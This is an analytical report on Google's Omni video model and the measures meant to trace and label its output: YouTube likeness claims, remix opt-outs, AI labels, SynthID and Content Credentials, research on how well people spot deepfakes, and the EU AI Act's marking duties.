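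When somebody objects to a video, YouTube's reviewers consider whether it is altered or synthetic, whether it looks realistic and whether viewers can uniquely identify the person before deciding whether to remove it, according to Tech.co's *YouTube Now Lets You Report AI-Generated Videos That Look Like You*. They also take account of parody, satire and public interest, so YouTube may leave up an obvious joke about a politician even if it was made with the same technology as a convincing fake.

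A video can also receive a likeness claim, which can block it from being viewed at all. The uploader can accept the claim or dispute it. In August 2026 YouTube announced four grounds for a dispute, described in PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026):

- The person gave explicit consent.
- The video is parody or satire, or serves the public interest.
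- Nobody used AI to make or alter the content.
- The person doesn't appear in the video.

Labelling a video as AI-generated is not a defence against a claim, because telling viewers that a face is fake doesn't give the uploader permission to use it. Claims also apply to private and unlisted videos. A claim doesn't count as a strike against the channel, so someone who uploads a fake may lose the video without any wider penalty from the claim.

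The two routes differ in whether the uploader learns who complained, which matters to people who worry about retaliation. In *YT privacy AI complaint*, YouTube promises not to give the uploader a complainant's name without consent. For likeness claims, though, YouTube said the uploader would see on the video's details page who filed the claim and whose likeness the system had found.

### Voices, missed videos and missing figures

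For most of 2026, likeness detection searched only for faces. In September, YouTube announced that it would add speaking voices. The headline of Macdonald's *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (2026) implies that the feature had already launched, but Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, reported that it was due later in the year. Both said it was meant to make matches more accurate. That suggests YouTube will use the voice to help confirm a face match, so the tool might not find a cloned voice in a video that doesn't show the person's face.

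On 4 December, YouTube began releasing a separate tool for singing voices to artists and their representatives (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). It scans for AI-generated imitations of a participating artist's singing. There appears to be no announcement that the speaking-voice feature has launched, so anyone whose speaking voice has been cloned still has to find the video and complain.

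Even for faces, the tool has large gaps. It doesn't search videos uploaded before the person enrolled, so somebody who signs up after discovering one fake won't get a list of earlier ones. It can't search other websites or private messages. People under 18 can't enrol, although a legal guardian can file a privacy complaint for them. YouTube acknowledges that the tool misses some altered videos of enrolled people and sometimes lists genuine footage.

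YouTube has published no exact figures on matches or removals. In March 2026 it said creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the previous year. Amjad Hanif, its vice president of creator products, said most matches turned out to be "fairly benign or additive to their overall business", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). YouTube also called the number of removals "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*.

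These statements could mean that harmful fakes are rare or that the tool misses many of them. To tell which, we would need the number of matches, the number of removal requests that YouTube refused, and an estimate of the fakes it never found. The early users were also unusual, since a popular creator may welcome a fan's AI video as free publicity, while a schoolteacher has little to gain from one. Harmful fakes did reach the site. PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* reports that scam videos used a financial creator's likeness in January 2026 and that YouTube was slow to remove them.

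### One photograph and every control

A man might want to embarrass a former colleague who isn't famous. Without her knowledge, he could upload a photograph of her to Omni and ask for a realistic video of her drinking whisky at her desk.

The avatar recording can't stop him, because he doesn't need an avatar. The policy might forbid the clip as misrepresentation, but Omni could still make it unless the model or its filters refused. Neither the photograph nor the prompt shows whether she agreed. A filter could compare the photograph with a list of famous faces, but she wouldn't be on the list. A request for nudity or violence would be easier to recognise as abusive than a request for a woman with a drink. Google could refuse every photograph of a person, but that would also block harmless videos people want to make of themselves or their families.

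If a man uses Omni to make a clip of a woman, the SynthID mark and Content Credentials can reveal that AI was involved, but only if somebody checks and the evidence survives until then. If he sends the clip to her employer in a private message, she may never see it and so can't check it herself, and the employer has to think of uploading it to the Gemini app or the Detector.

If he posts it on YouTube instead, a label could warn viewers without her doing anything. Likeness detection could alert her only if she had enrolled before he uploaded the clip and the system recognised her face. She would then have to review the match and ask for removal. Few people without an audience are likely to have given YouTube an ID and a face template in case this happens.

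Otherwise she has to learn about the video some other way. She can then file a privacy complaint with YouTube. When YouTube began accepting these complaints about AI-generated likenesses in 2024, it gave uploaders 48 hours to act on them, according to Engadget's *New YouTube policy lets you request the removal of AI-generated content*. Her case would be fairly strong, since the clip is realistic, identifies her and serves no obvious public interest.

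She can also report the man's use of AI to Google if he made the clip in the Gemini app. She has to be at least 18, pass a selfie check and upload a copy of the clip. She can't submit the form if Google's automated system classifies the clip as not made by Google AI. Google doesn't explain how the system works, but if it relies on the SynthID mark, damage to the mark could block a genuine complaint. The form accepts only videos of 4 to 60 seconds, although Omni can generate three-second clips.

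If Google upholds her complaint, it may restrict or block the man's account. It won't tell her how the investigation is going. It also won't remove the video through this process, so she has to ask each website that hosts a copy to take it down.

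## What viewers of YouTube Shorts are shown

PPC Land (2026) reported a March 2026 figure of about 200 billion daily views for YouTube Shorts. In October, Google reported about a million SynthID checks a day, or one for every 200,000 Shorts views. A large gap is unsurprising because many Shorts contain no AI. Still, almost everyone who watches an AI-made Short will know only what YouTube displays about its origin.

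### Remixing someone else's Short

Remix has been part of Shorts since late 2023. Its ordinary editing tools let a user take a few seconds from another video, place it behind or beside their own footage, or borrow its sound. YouTube later added generative AI. Extend with AI, introduced in September 2025, continued another person's clip with generated footage. In March 2026, YouTube's *Reimagine* (2026) announced a tool that used Veo, an earlier Google video model, to turn a single frame of a Short into a new eight-second clip. Omni can work from up to ten seconds of the original instead of one frame, so a remix can follow its action much more closely.

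The user opens an eligible Short, taps "Remix" and types a prompt or accepts a suggested one, optionally adding reference photos. Omni then generates a new video, with new sound that matches the prompt and the original scene. One of YouTube's examples restyles a scene to look like the 1990s. Tapping "Reimagine" and then "Add me to this scene" inserts the user's avatar.

The remix carries a digital watermark, identifying metadata and a link to the original Short. Google's other descriptions of Omni indicate that the watermark is SynthID and the metadata is Content Credentials. The link, which appears in the Shorts player, can be more informative than either. A mark shows only that AI made or edited something in the clip, but a viewer who opens the original can see what changed, such as a flood added to a dry street.

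Users can also remix a remix, so the first link may lead to another AI-made video. YouTube lists the source video and later remixes on linked pages, which should help viewers who follow the links find the original footage. YouTube notifies the original creator about remixes, but sends at most one summary a day and three a week, so a remix could collect views for a day or more before the creator learns of it.

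### The opt-out

YouTube lets people remix every eligible Short unless its creator opts out. To opt out, the creator opens YouTube Studio, the site's management tool, on a computer, finds "Shorts remixing" in the video's settings and chooses "Allow only audio remixing". Creators can change many existing videos at once. Most can't use this setting to stop people from reusing a Short's sound, because YouTube offers that option only to partners with a more advanced version of Studio.

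When a creator opts a Short out of remixing, YouTube also deletes existing video remixes of it and emails the people who made them. Those people keep the views in their lifetime totals but may not have the right to upload the remix again. The creator doesn't have to complain about each remix separately. Copies that people have already downloaded or sent to a messaging group are not deleted.

The setting doesn't seem to distinguish between AI and ordinary remixes. When YouTube tested its earlier AI tools in February, PPC Land (2026) reported that creators who refused AI remixes also lost ordinary video remixes. PPC Land later suggested that YouTube had separated the two controls for the Omni release, but the instructions in the same article still use a single setting for all video remixing. A creator who wants fans' side-by-side reactions but not AI alterations of her videos apparently has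 to accept or refuse both.

### Creators' objections and YouTube's reply

Creators were complaining about Reimagine before Omni arrived. In early May, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users of YouTube's Reddit forum objected that YouTube had applied generative AI to their videos by default. One creator called the forced feature unacceptable. The article also criticised the opt-out, because the mobile app didn't offer it and there was no single switch for a whole channel. Creators had to change the setting on their existing Shorts and then remember to do so for each new upload.

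The objection grew stronger after the Omni release. In Digiday's *YouTube’s AI remix push exposes a looming reckoning for the creator economy*, Donatas Smailys, chief executive of the creator-marketing company Billo, said that if people have to opt out to stop the use of their content, "that's not consent." He argued that creators depend on their audience's trust, and that remixing a person's likeness without explicit consent damages that trust.

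Jonathan Chanti of Reign Maker Group, a creator-economy company, thought AI remixes could extend a video's life and reach, but he warned of sponsorship conflicts and realistic manipulation at scale. For example, somebody could replace the drink in a sponsored cooking video with a competitor's, and the link would credit the original creator for a clip that her sponsor might object to. Digiday pointed out that viewers might not follow the link.

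People who make remixes also take a risk. Frank Poe, a lawyer for creators, said it was unclear whether someone who posts Gemini's output owns all of it, and that a copyright claim could put that person in breach of YouTube's terms. He saw nothing from Google that would protect them.

YouTube didn't respond to Digiday. A staff member replied to creators on YouTube's community forum, telling them that they decide how their work is used and can disable visual remixing for one video or many. In its launch announcement, YouTube said creators were "always in control of their content". Some people in advertising agreed, including Jacquie Kostuk of the agency FUSE Create, who told Digiday that the label, the link and the opt-out gave creators more control than they would otherwise have.

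YouTube's reply accurately describes what creators can do, and the option to change videos in bulk answers Digiday's concern that they might have to edit every old Short individually. But Smailys was objecting to AI remixes being enabled by default. YouTube treats a creator's silence as permission, even if the creator has never heard of Omni or stopped checking the channel years ago. It could ask creators first, though it would then have far fewer Shorts to offer its users for remixing.

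### What uploaders must disclose

YouTube has labelled AI videos since 2024, mainly by relying on uploaders to disclose them. Under the older rules, viewers had to expand the description to see most labels. YouTube put a more prominent label on the player for sensitive subjects such as health, elections and natural disasters. In May 2026 it began placing labels according to how realistic the content looks rather than its subject.

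As of October, YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires uploaders to disclose AI content that does any of the following:

- attributes invented words or actions to a real person
- changes footage of an actual place or event
- depicts an invented scene realistically
- creates music that is the main focus of the video

The woman in the flood example would have to answer "Yes" to the "AI use" question when she uploads her clip, because Omni altered footage of a real street. YouTube's examples of content that must be disclosed include a realistic tornado approaching a real city. Uploaders don't have to disclose a video of a person riding a unicorn through a fantasy world, or minor edits such as colour correction, background blur, sharpening or a voiceover in a clone of their own voice. If the woman had filmed a real flood and used Omni only to brighten the picture, she would probably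 not have to disclose the edit.

The music rule came later than the others. In October, *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that YouTube had introduced measures to identify AI-made music in its main app and on YouTube Music.

### Where the label appears

YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* describes three positions for AI disclosures. On a Short with realistic AI content, the label appears over the video. On a longer video with such content, it appears directly below the player and above the description. If the content is unrealistic, animated or only slightly altered, the disclosure appears only in the expanded description.

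The last group matters for Omni because restyling is one of the main things people can do with a remix. A Short that Omni has turned into a cartoon should get no label on the picture, although AI generated every frame. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* leaves this out and says that every labelled video would carry a visible marker. The rule is reasonable for obvious cartoons, since few viewers will mistake one for camera footage. It is harder to apply to a clip that looks real on a small phone screen and artificial on a large one. YouTube's help page also doesn't guarantee a label on the player for realistic content, saying only that one "may" appear.

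The description can contain more detail than the label. If YouTube took the information from Content Credentials, an "Info from" line can name the authority that signed the record. A viewer who opens the description might learn which company vouches for the claim that AI made the video.

YouTube says a label by itself doesn't affect recommendations or a video's eligibility to earn money. But YouTube recommends videos partly by how long people watch them, so, as PPC Land pointed out, a labelled video would spread less if viewers tended to skip it, which gives some uploaders a reason to avoid the label. Music has since become a partial exception on earnings. In December, Diab announced that YouTube would exclude fully AI-made tracks from subscription payouts, though this rule doesn't necessarily depend on how the tracks are labelled.

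### When YouTube adds the label itself

YouTube doesn't rely entirely on what uploaders disclose. It can add a label automatically on three grounds.

YouTube automatically labels videos made with its own AI tools, such as Omni in Shorts Remix.

Second, YouTube reads Content Credentials. According to a March 2026 version of its help page, YouTube carries the information forward if the record is valid, uses version 2.1 or later of the format and indicates that AI made the entire video. The woman's flood clip began as a camera recording, so it might not meet the last condition if Omni's record describes it as edited. A harmless AI video of a dancing teapot could then get an automatic label from its record while a false flood on a real street would not. In October the help page listed "content that contains C2PA metadata" without this restriction, so YouTube may have widened the rule or merely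 shortened the explanation.

Since May 2026, YouTube has used what it calls "internal signals" to look for significant photorealistic AI use when an uploader doesn't say whether a video contains AI. YouTube hasn't explained what these signals are or published error rates for them, but they probably include an AI-content classifier.

YouTube notifies uploaders in Studio when it adds a label automatically. Uploaders who think the label is wrong can usually remove it by answering "No" to the AI question. They can't remove it if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or if a YouTube reviewer applied the label. They also can't remove a label based on Content Credentials, at least when the credentials indicate that the video was made entirely with AI.

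In May, 9to5Google noted that YouTube had given little detail on whether it reviews requests to remove a label. The October help page still doesn't mention a review, only that the uploader changes their answer. This protects uploaders whose real footage is labeled by mistake, but it appears to let dishonest uploaders remove correct labels just as easily. In May, YouTube promised automatic labels only for uploaders who leave the question unanswered, so it is also unclear whether its systems can overrule someone who answers "No" from the start.

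The main deterrent is that YouTube may remove content from people who consistently fail to disclose AI, or suspend them from its Partner Program. This threat matters to people who earn a living from their channels, but it does little to deter someone who opens a new account to post a single fake. That person has almost nothing to lose, and one omission isn't a "consistent" failure to disclose.

### Whether YouTube reads SynthID marks

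It is not publicly known whether YouTube scans uploads for SynthID marks. The Next Web reported that YouTube's automatic detection would be able to read Content Credentials and SynthID, but acknowledged in the same article that YouTube hadn't specified its technical methods. PPC Land also described SynthID as one of the signals YouTube uses. YouTube's announcement and help pages, however, mention only its own tools, C2PA metadata and internal systems.

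The "internal systems" could include a SynthID decoder, since Google owns both YouTube and SynthID. Scanning for SynthID would be particularly useful for videos that have lost their Content Credentials. Until YouTube confirms that it does this, a viewer shouldn't treat a missing label as evidence that YouTube looked for a watermark and found none.

Even if YouTube reads the marks, it couldn't rely on them alone to decide which videos to label. Its disclosure rule depends on whether AI changed the content in a meaningful and realistic way, which a mark doesn't show. The video of the false flood and the brightened video of a real flood could both carry the same kind of mark, but only the false one clearly needs a label. YouTube would also need other evidence, such as a classifier's estimate, the editing record or a reviewer's judgement.

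### Three floods on the same street

Viewers could see very different information on three realistic Shorts that show the same street under the same flood. A stranger makes the first by opening a Short of the dry street and adding the flood with Omni in Remix. The woman makes the second in the Gemini app, downloads it and uploads it to YouTube. Someone else makes the third with a generator that adds neither a SynthID mark nor Content Credentials.

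| | Omni remix made in Shorts | Omni clip uploaded from the Gemini app | Clip from a generator that adds no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID mark | Yes | Yes, unless later editing has damaged it | No |
| Content Credentials | Yes | Yes, unless lost before the upload | No |
| Link to an original Short | Yes | No | No |
| Who has to disclose the AI | YouTube does it automatically | The uploader | The uploader |
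| Label if the uploader discloses nothing | Yes, from YouTube's own records | Likely if the record shows a fully AI-made video; otherwise uncertain | Only if YouTube's internal systems detect AI |
| Whether the uploader can remove an automatic label | No | Not if YouTube based it on a record of a fully AI-made video | Usually, unless a reviewer applied it |

Viewers are best informed about the remix. They should see a label over the picture and can open the original to compare the two streets. The stranger can't remove the label, and the woman who filmed the street can opt out, which deletes the remix.

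The Gemini clip depends much more on the woman. If she discloses the AI, viewers should see the same label as on the remix. If she doesn't, YouTube may still add one from the Content Credentials or its internal signals. YouTube's own records don't help here, because she made the clip in another Google product and uploaded it like any other file. (The Next Web counted Omni among YouTube's own tools, which is true of Omni in Remix but doesn't establish that YouTube recognises every Omni clip from elsewhere.)

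If she uploads a screen recording of the clip instead, the SynthID watermark may be the only signal left. YouTube would still have strong evidence that Google's AI was involved if it checks for SynthID, but otherwise it would have hardly more evidence than it has for the unmarked clip.

For the unmarked clip, YouTube can rely only on the uploader's honesty, its own internal signals and any later reports or reviews. The labels on the other two Shorts could even make the unmarked one more convincing, which is known as the implied truth effect. Whether labels change what people believe is a question for the research on them.

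### When a clip leaves YouTube

A downloaded video file doesn't include YouTube's label or its link to the original. The label on a Short now appears over the picture, so someone who records the screen to share the video is more likely to capture the label than when it was in the description. Cropping the recording can still remove the label, even if the person only wants to remove the buttons around the video.

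A visible watermark is more durable because it is part of the picture. According to YouTube's May 2026 help page for avatars, every avatar video that a user downloads or publishes will have visible watermarks, SynthID and C2PA data. Clips from the Gemini app carried a small sparkle in the bottom right corner. People in the messaging group could have noticed it without knowing about SynthID, unless someone had cropped it out before the clip reached them.

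### The visible watermark becomes optional

On 14 August 2026 Google announced that Gemini users could turn off the visible sparkle watermark. The new setting, called Media Watermark, covers images, music and videos, including Omni videos. According to Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026), Google said that SynthID marks and C2PA metadata would always stay in the files. Google also planned to bring the setting to Flow, its video studio, and later to Search. Google doesn't offer the setting in countries that legally require a visible watermark, such as China.

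Users had been asking Google to remove the visible watermark. When Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, invited people to name their biggest complaints, its removal was among the ten most popular requests. In *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, a post on Google's developer forum, one user complained that the logo ruled out everything "from an instagram post to a feature film", but had no objection to the invisible mark.

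Google said little about why it made the visible watermark optional. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* found no specific reason for the change but quoted Woodward calling it a "papercut fixed", meaning a small annoyance removed. According to *Szykujcie się na prawdziwy zalew slopu. Dzięki, Google* (2026), on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, Google explained that many people were cutting the watermark out anyway, so there was little point in making it compulsory.

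Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026) welcomed the decision for much the same reason. Anyone who wanted to pass off AI media as something else could already crop out the logo, while honest users had to put up with it in presentations and on websites. Google had already made exceptions in 2025, when it released the image model Nano Banana Pro and dropped the visible watermark for subscribers to its most expensive plan and for developers using AI Studio.

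Spider's Web was more critical. In its headline, it sarcastically thanked Google and told readers to prepare for a deluge of "slop" (low-quality AI content). It accepted that people could remove the sparkle in seconds, but argued that the sparkle had given ordinary viewers a quick and intuitive signal. It also pointed out that Google was following its competitors, since neither OpenAI nor Meta used visible watermarks.

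Both sides have a point, because they are thinking of different users. The sparkle never did much to stop people determined to deceive. It was more useful when somebody made a clip as a joke and posted it without explanation, and other people passed it on. Google has kept some of this benefit by leaving the sparkle on by default, so people who never open the settings will still produce marked clips. But people who want their clips to look professional have a good reason to turn it off, and viewers may be most likely to believe those clips.

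Woodward said people could still ask Gemini or Google Search whether AI had made something, though Search may not be able to check video. More importantly, people have to be suspicious before they ask. If the woman switches off the sparkle and sends her flood clip directly to the messaging group, the SynthID mark is still in every frame, but nothing on screen prompts anyone to check for it.

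## How outside observers, research and law judge the measures

Journalists generally welcomed Google's provenance tools in 2026, but several doubted that the tools would do much against deliberate deception. Weatherbed (2026), in *It's make or break time for AI labeling systems*, was pleased that Google would check for SynthID marks and Content Credentials in one place, since a suspicious file may carry only one of them. She thought the checks in Chrome were especially useful because it is the dominant browser and many websites show no provenance information.

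She also thought SynthID had the better record so far. She had rarely seen anyone expose a fake with C2PA data, but could recall several cases of fact-checkers citing SynthID. This is one reporter's impression, but it fits the technology, since platforms often strip C2PA data from files while SynthID's mark is in the pixels. When the public Detector opened in October, Simons wrote that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. That is fair for most positive results, although AI may have only edited the file.

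Google's role made some reporters uneasy. Sims (2026), in *Google is making AI images easier to create*, held Gemini "partially responsible" for fakes becoming harder to spot, and Weatherbed described Google as "both the supplier and the solution". She could forgive this if SynthID made a noticeable difference, but she wasn't hopeful. Google did hold back speech editing, and The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash* reports that some coverage took this as a deliberate step away from voice deepfakes.

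A fake made with Omni is easier to trace than the same fake from a generator that adds no mark. This helps only if someone would have made the fake anyway, and Omni also makes convincing fakes cheaper and easier to produce. Google has published nothing that would let outsiders compare the two effects.

### Generators that add no mark

A checker can find a mark only if someone added one. Weatherbed doubted that many of the open-source models behind the worst deepfakes would adopt SynthID or C2PA. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), acknowledged in *I/O 2026*, the edited text of his conference speech, that the approach "only works at scale if more partners decide to watermark" their output.

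Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case for SynthID. Its encoder is separate from the generator, so a person running the model could skip the marking step. Publishing the encoder with the model would also give attackers a copy to study, and SynthID's security currently depends partly on keeping its networks private. Developers of open models therefore can't adopt it on the same terms as OpenAI.

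Adoption has grown among companies that keep their models private. The Detector now reads OpenAI's and Kakao's marks, and Apple is due to follow. But Meta runs its own checker for pictures from its Muse Image models. In July, Reuters found that this checker missed Meta's own fakes after they were cropped, as Constantin reported. So even if every large company marked its output, a viewer might have to try several checkers, and some might fail after a simple edit.

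The number of adopters is also a poor guide to how many deceptive videos the Detector can catch, because people who want to deceive can choose generators that add no mark. Suppose 90 of every 100 AI videos online carry a readable mark, and ten of the 100 are made to deceive, eight of them with generators that add no mark. The Detector would then recognise 90% of AI videos but only 20% of the deceptive ones. Nobody has published the real shares.

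Google DeepMind presents watermarking as a partial solution, and Gowal and colleagues placed it alongside C2PA metadata and reverse image search. They also argued that establishing provenance differs from detecting AI content, because even a perfect AI-content classifier might not tell a viewer which company's model made a video. They considered existing classifiers generally less reliable than watermarks. This is a good reason to use watermarks where they exist, but a viewer whose video came from a generator that adds none has little to go on besides classifiers and ordinary investigation.

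MediaPost's *Google's New-And-Improved Method For Verifying Synthetic Content* (2026) warned that "relying blindly on AI detection" could expose advertising campaigns to severe risks when software buys ad space automatically. For example, an advertiser that treated every video without a detected mark as genuine could pay to appear beside unmarked fakes.

Viewers can also ask a chatbot whether something is AI-generated, but research gives mixed support for this. Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, tested six AI models on 50 real photographs of faces and 350 generated ones. GPT-5.2 correctly picked the fake from a pair of pictures 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate experiment, Gemini was 10% less accurate at recognising its own pictures when they carried SynthID marks than when they didn't.

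Gemini judged the pictures from their appearance, without the SynthID decoder's result, so a mark would not necessarily make it more accurate. Salamon and colleagues suggested that adding the mark may smooth away small flaws that reveal a fake. Their other sets had only 50 pictures each, so if these sets were similar in size, the drop in accuracy could amount to about five pictures. The experiment is still a reason to consider Gemini's visual judgment a poor fallback when a mark check fails.

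### Checking starts with suspicion

Pichai justified Google's tools partly by telling the conference that people correctly identify high-quality deepfake videos "only about a quarter of the time". If that is true, people are least likely to check the best fakes, because someone who thinks a video is real has no reason to look for a mark in it. The figure is therefore a good argument for marking AI video, but a weak one for relying on viewers to ask whether a video is AI-generated.

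Pichai's own example has the same problem. According to Bushey (2026), in *Your next Google Chrome update could stop AI scams and fake videos*, he went on stage and showed a fake viral picture of himself eating a hamburger, which had fooled people on social media. Chrome users would soon be able to select such a picture and ask whether AI made it, but the people who had believed this one had no reason to ask.

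Pichai didn't name the research behind his figure. The closest match is an experiment in Korshunov and Marcel's *Deepfake detection* (2020), in which participants recognised "well done" deepfakes as fake in 24.5% of cases. If this is the source, the figure was more than five years old when Pichai used it, and it measured something narrower than he implied.

Korshunov and Marcel chose 60 deepfakes from a Facebook database, along with the 60 original videos they were made from. In each fake, software had replaced one person's face with another's. The researchers sorted the fakes into five groups of 12, from very easy to very difficult to spot. Sixty people at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, including doctoral students, scientists and administrators, each watched 40 of the 120 clips. They saw the cropped face beside the full video and said whether the clip was real or fake, or that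 they didn't know. After the researchers removed five inattentive participants, each clip had about 19 answers.

The 24.5% therefore seems to rest on only a dozen clips and about 220 answers. The researchers had also picked those clips because they looked convincing, so the study's design partly accounts for the low score. Participants were right 71.1% of the time on fakes in the "easy" group and 82.2% of the time on the originals. Over all 120 clips, they distinguished real from fake better than the two detection programs in the study.

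A score of 25% also sounds worse than guessing, but it isn't, because it counts only the fakes. Participants mostly assumed that faces were real. They would have scored badly on good fakes and well on originals even if they couldn't tell the two apart. Averaging the results for the best fakes and the originals gives

(24.5% + 82.2%) / 2 ≈ 53%,

which is close to the 50% that guessing would give. "People can hardly tell the best fakes from real video" would be a fairer summary than "people are wrong three times out of four".

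Later research broadly agrees, although results differ between videos and still pictures. In a large study at the University of Florida (2026), people judged real and fake videos correctly about two-thirds of the time, while detection programs did no better than chance. The researchers thought people had noticed small inconsistencies in movement, expression and timing. With still pictures, people performed at chance and programs were up to 97% accurate. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) identified nine studies that measured how well people recognise photorealistic fake faces, and in many of them untrained people performed near chance.

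People also tend to misjudge their ability to spot deepfakes. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, reports that people's confidence poorly matched their accuracy. Korshunov and Marcel's participants rarely chose "I do not know", even when they were wrong. This matters for tools that check a video only when the viewer asks, because a confident viewer won't ask.

None of these results measures how often people recognise Omni video. Face swaps from 2020 often had visible errors around the face, which newer generators may avoid. But Omni can invent a whole scene, which leaves more places for errors. Korshunov and Marcel also told their participants to look for fakes, and they expected people scrolling through social media to notice far fewer.

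Kohli responded to the problem of trust by saying that clear context "helps you make informed decisions about what to trust", as Constantin quoted him. That is true for people who check, but others will see the context only if it appears automatically, as a label does.

### What labels and warnings change

General warnings seem to help little. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes an experiment in which researchers warned viewers that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, but 78.4% failed to identify it correctly. Participants were more likely to mistake a genuine video for the fake than to pick the right one. Among those who chose only one video, 39% were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* describes an experiment with political deepfakes in which people did only slightly better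 than chance, even with warnings or incentives.

With a warning of this kind, viewers learn that fakes exist but still have to work out which videos are fake. YouTube attaches its label to a specific video, so viewers don't have to spot the fake themselves. For the label, it matters more whether they stop believing a video once they know it is fake.

Warning viewers that a video is fake often doesn't fully remove its influence. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, each with fewer than 300 participants. People watched a deepfake of somebody confessing to wrongdoing, and some of them first read a warning that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence on their judgement of the person's guilt but didn't remove it. Some participants who believed the warning still relied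 on the confession. In the flood example, a neighbour could read YouTube's label, accept it, and still feel later that the street is prone to flooding.

Labels can also lower trust in accurate material. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, ran two experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". The experiments tested written headlines, so the size of the effect may be different for video. But the results support YouTube's decision not to put a prominent label on every small AI edit, since a label on a brightened video of a real flood could make people doubt that the flood happened.

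The implied truth effect has direct experimental support, though the best-known evidence concerns fact-checks. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied 6,839 Americans in two experiments. In one, participants were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none had a warning. When the researchers marked some headlines as false, participants were willing to share 16.1% of the marked headlines and 36.2% of the unmarked false ones.

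Those percentages allow a rough estimate of when partial labelling backfires. If warnings cover a share *c* of the false headlines, the share that people would pass on is

16.1% × *c* + 36.2% × (1 − *c*).

This equals the original 29.8% when *c* is about 32%. If warnings covered fewer false headlines than that, people would have shared more falsehoods overall than with no warnings. The calculation assumes that the effect on unmarked headlines is the same at every level of coverage, which is unlikely. An AI label is also weaker than a "false" label, so 32% isn't a target for YouTube. Still, the estimate shows why incomplete coverage could do harm as well as limit the benefit. YouTube could test for this harm by comparing what viewers believe about unlabelled fakes when other Shorts carry labels and when they don't, but it has published no such test.

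### Google controls both the mark and the detector

The public Detector largely resolved Weatherbed's complaint about having to use Gemini for checks, but Google still makes the encoder and decoder, sets the detection threshold, and decides how many files people may check.

Google has a sound security reason for keeping the decoder private. An attacker with a copy could measure how each small change to a picture affects the detection score, and keep making the changes that lower it. On the public website, the attacker must upload versions one at a time and learns only whether the mark is still there. Gowal and colleagues also wanted to stop people from training a copy of the system on its answers.

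Google has been more open about SynthID for text than for images and video. It noted in its May announcement that it had released the text method as open-source software. That method uses secret keys, so anyone can read the code without being able to detect or forge another company's marks. The image and video methods depend on keeping the trained networks secret.

Limits on the number of checks mean that outsiders can hardly measure Google's error rates. If a university tested the checker on *n* unmarked videos and got no false positives, it could be 95% confident that the false positive rate for video was below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 videos, or 300 days with a single Gemini account at ten video checks a day. The Detector wouldn't easily make this faster, because its terms ban automated bulk checks.

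Outside tests matter because companies can miss problems in their own tools or test them under conditions that differ from ordinary use. Because Reuters could run Meta's checker itself, it could show that the checker missed cropped pictures. For SynthID, the published evidence conflicts. DeepMind's own tests found that the image watermark survived nearly all everyday edits, whereas Salamon and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues in which even basic alterations weakened SynthID signals. DeepMind and Han's group may have tested different versions of the system or counted failure differently, and there is no shared test to settle the question.

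Google could let independent laboratories test SynthID detection without publishing the decoder. It already lets selected businesses send files to its detection service automatically, and it could give laboratories similar access if they agreed to publish the error rates and keep any attack methods confidential. Google would still control the system, but people would rely less on its word about how well the system works.

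### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act makes some of these voluntary measures mandatory. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect the content as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The duty doesn't apply where AI only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's material.

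Omni appears to meet the basic requirement, since its clips carry both a SynthID mark and Content Credentials. It is harder to judge whether the marking is robust enough, because Google has published no error rates for edited video. Interoperability is also uncertain. Content Credentials follow an open standard, so other companies' software can read them, but outsiders can read a SynthID mark only through services that Google or its partners run.

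The fourth paragraph covers deepfakes. It requires the person or organisation using the AI, which the Act calls the deployer, to disclose clearly that AI generated or manipulated the content, no later than a viewer's first exposure to it. A less intrusive disclosure is enough for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. An invisible mark can't meet this duty because an ordinary viewer can't see it.

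The Act's definition of a deepfake covers real places and events as well as people, so the flood video would probably qualify. But the woman who made it might not have to disclose anything, because the Act doesn't count people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity as deployers. This paragraph of the Act therefore wouldn't protect the messaging group from one of its own members. A travel company that used the same video to discredit a rival resort would have to disclose that it was made with AI.

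Google's decision to make the visible watermark, a small sparkle, optional doesn't clearly conflict with Article 50. A business that turns it off can still disclose its use of AI in a caption or a platform's label. Leaving the sparkle on might not be enough to comply, because a small symbol with no words may not count as a clear disclosure.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have given systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to comply with the marking duty. The compromise reached in May 2026 reportedly brought this deadline forward to 2 December 2026. The extra time applied only to marking, not to disclosing deepfakes. Google released the first Omni model in May 2026, early enough to qualify for the extra time. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 appeared after 2 August, which raises the legal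 question of whether an updated model counts as a system already on the market. Google had little need for the extra time because it marked Omni's output from the first day.

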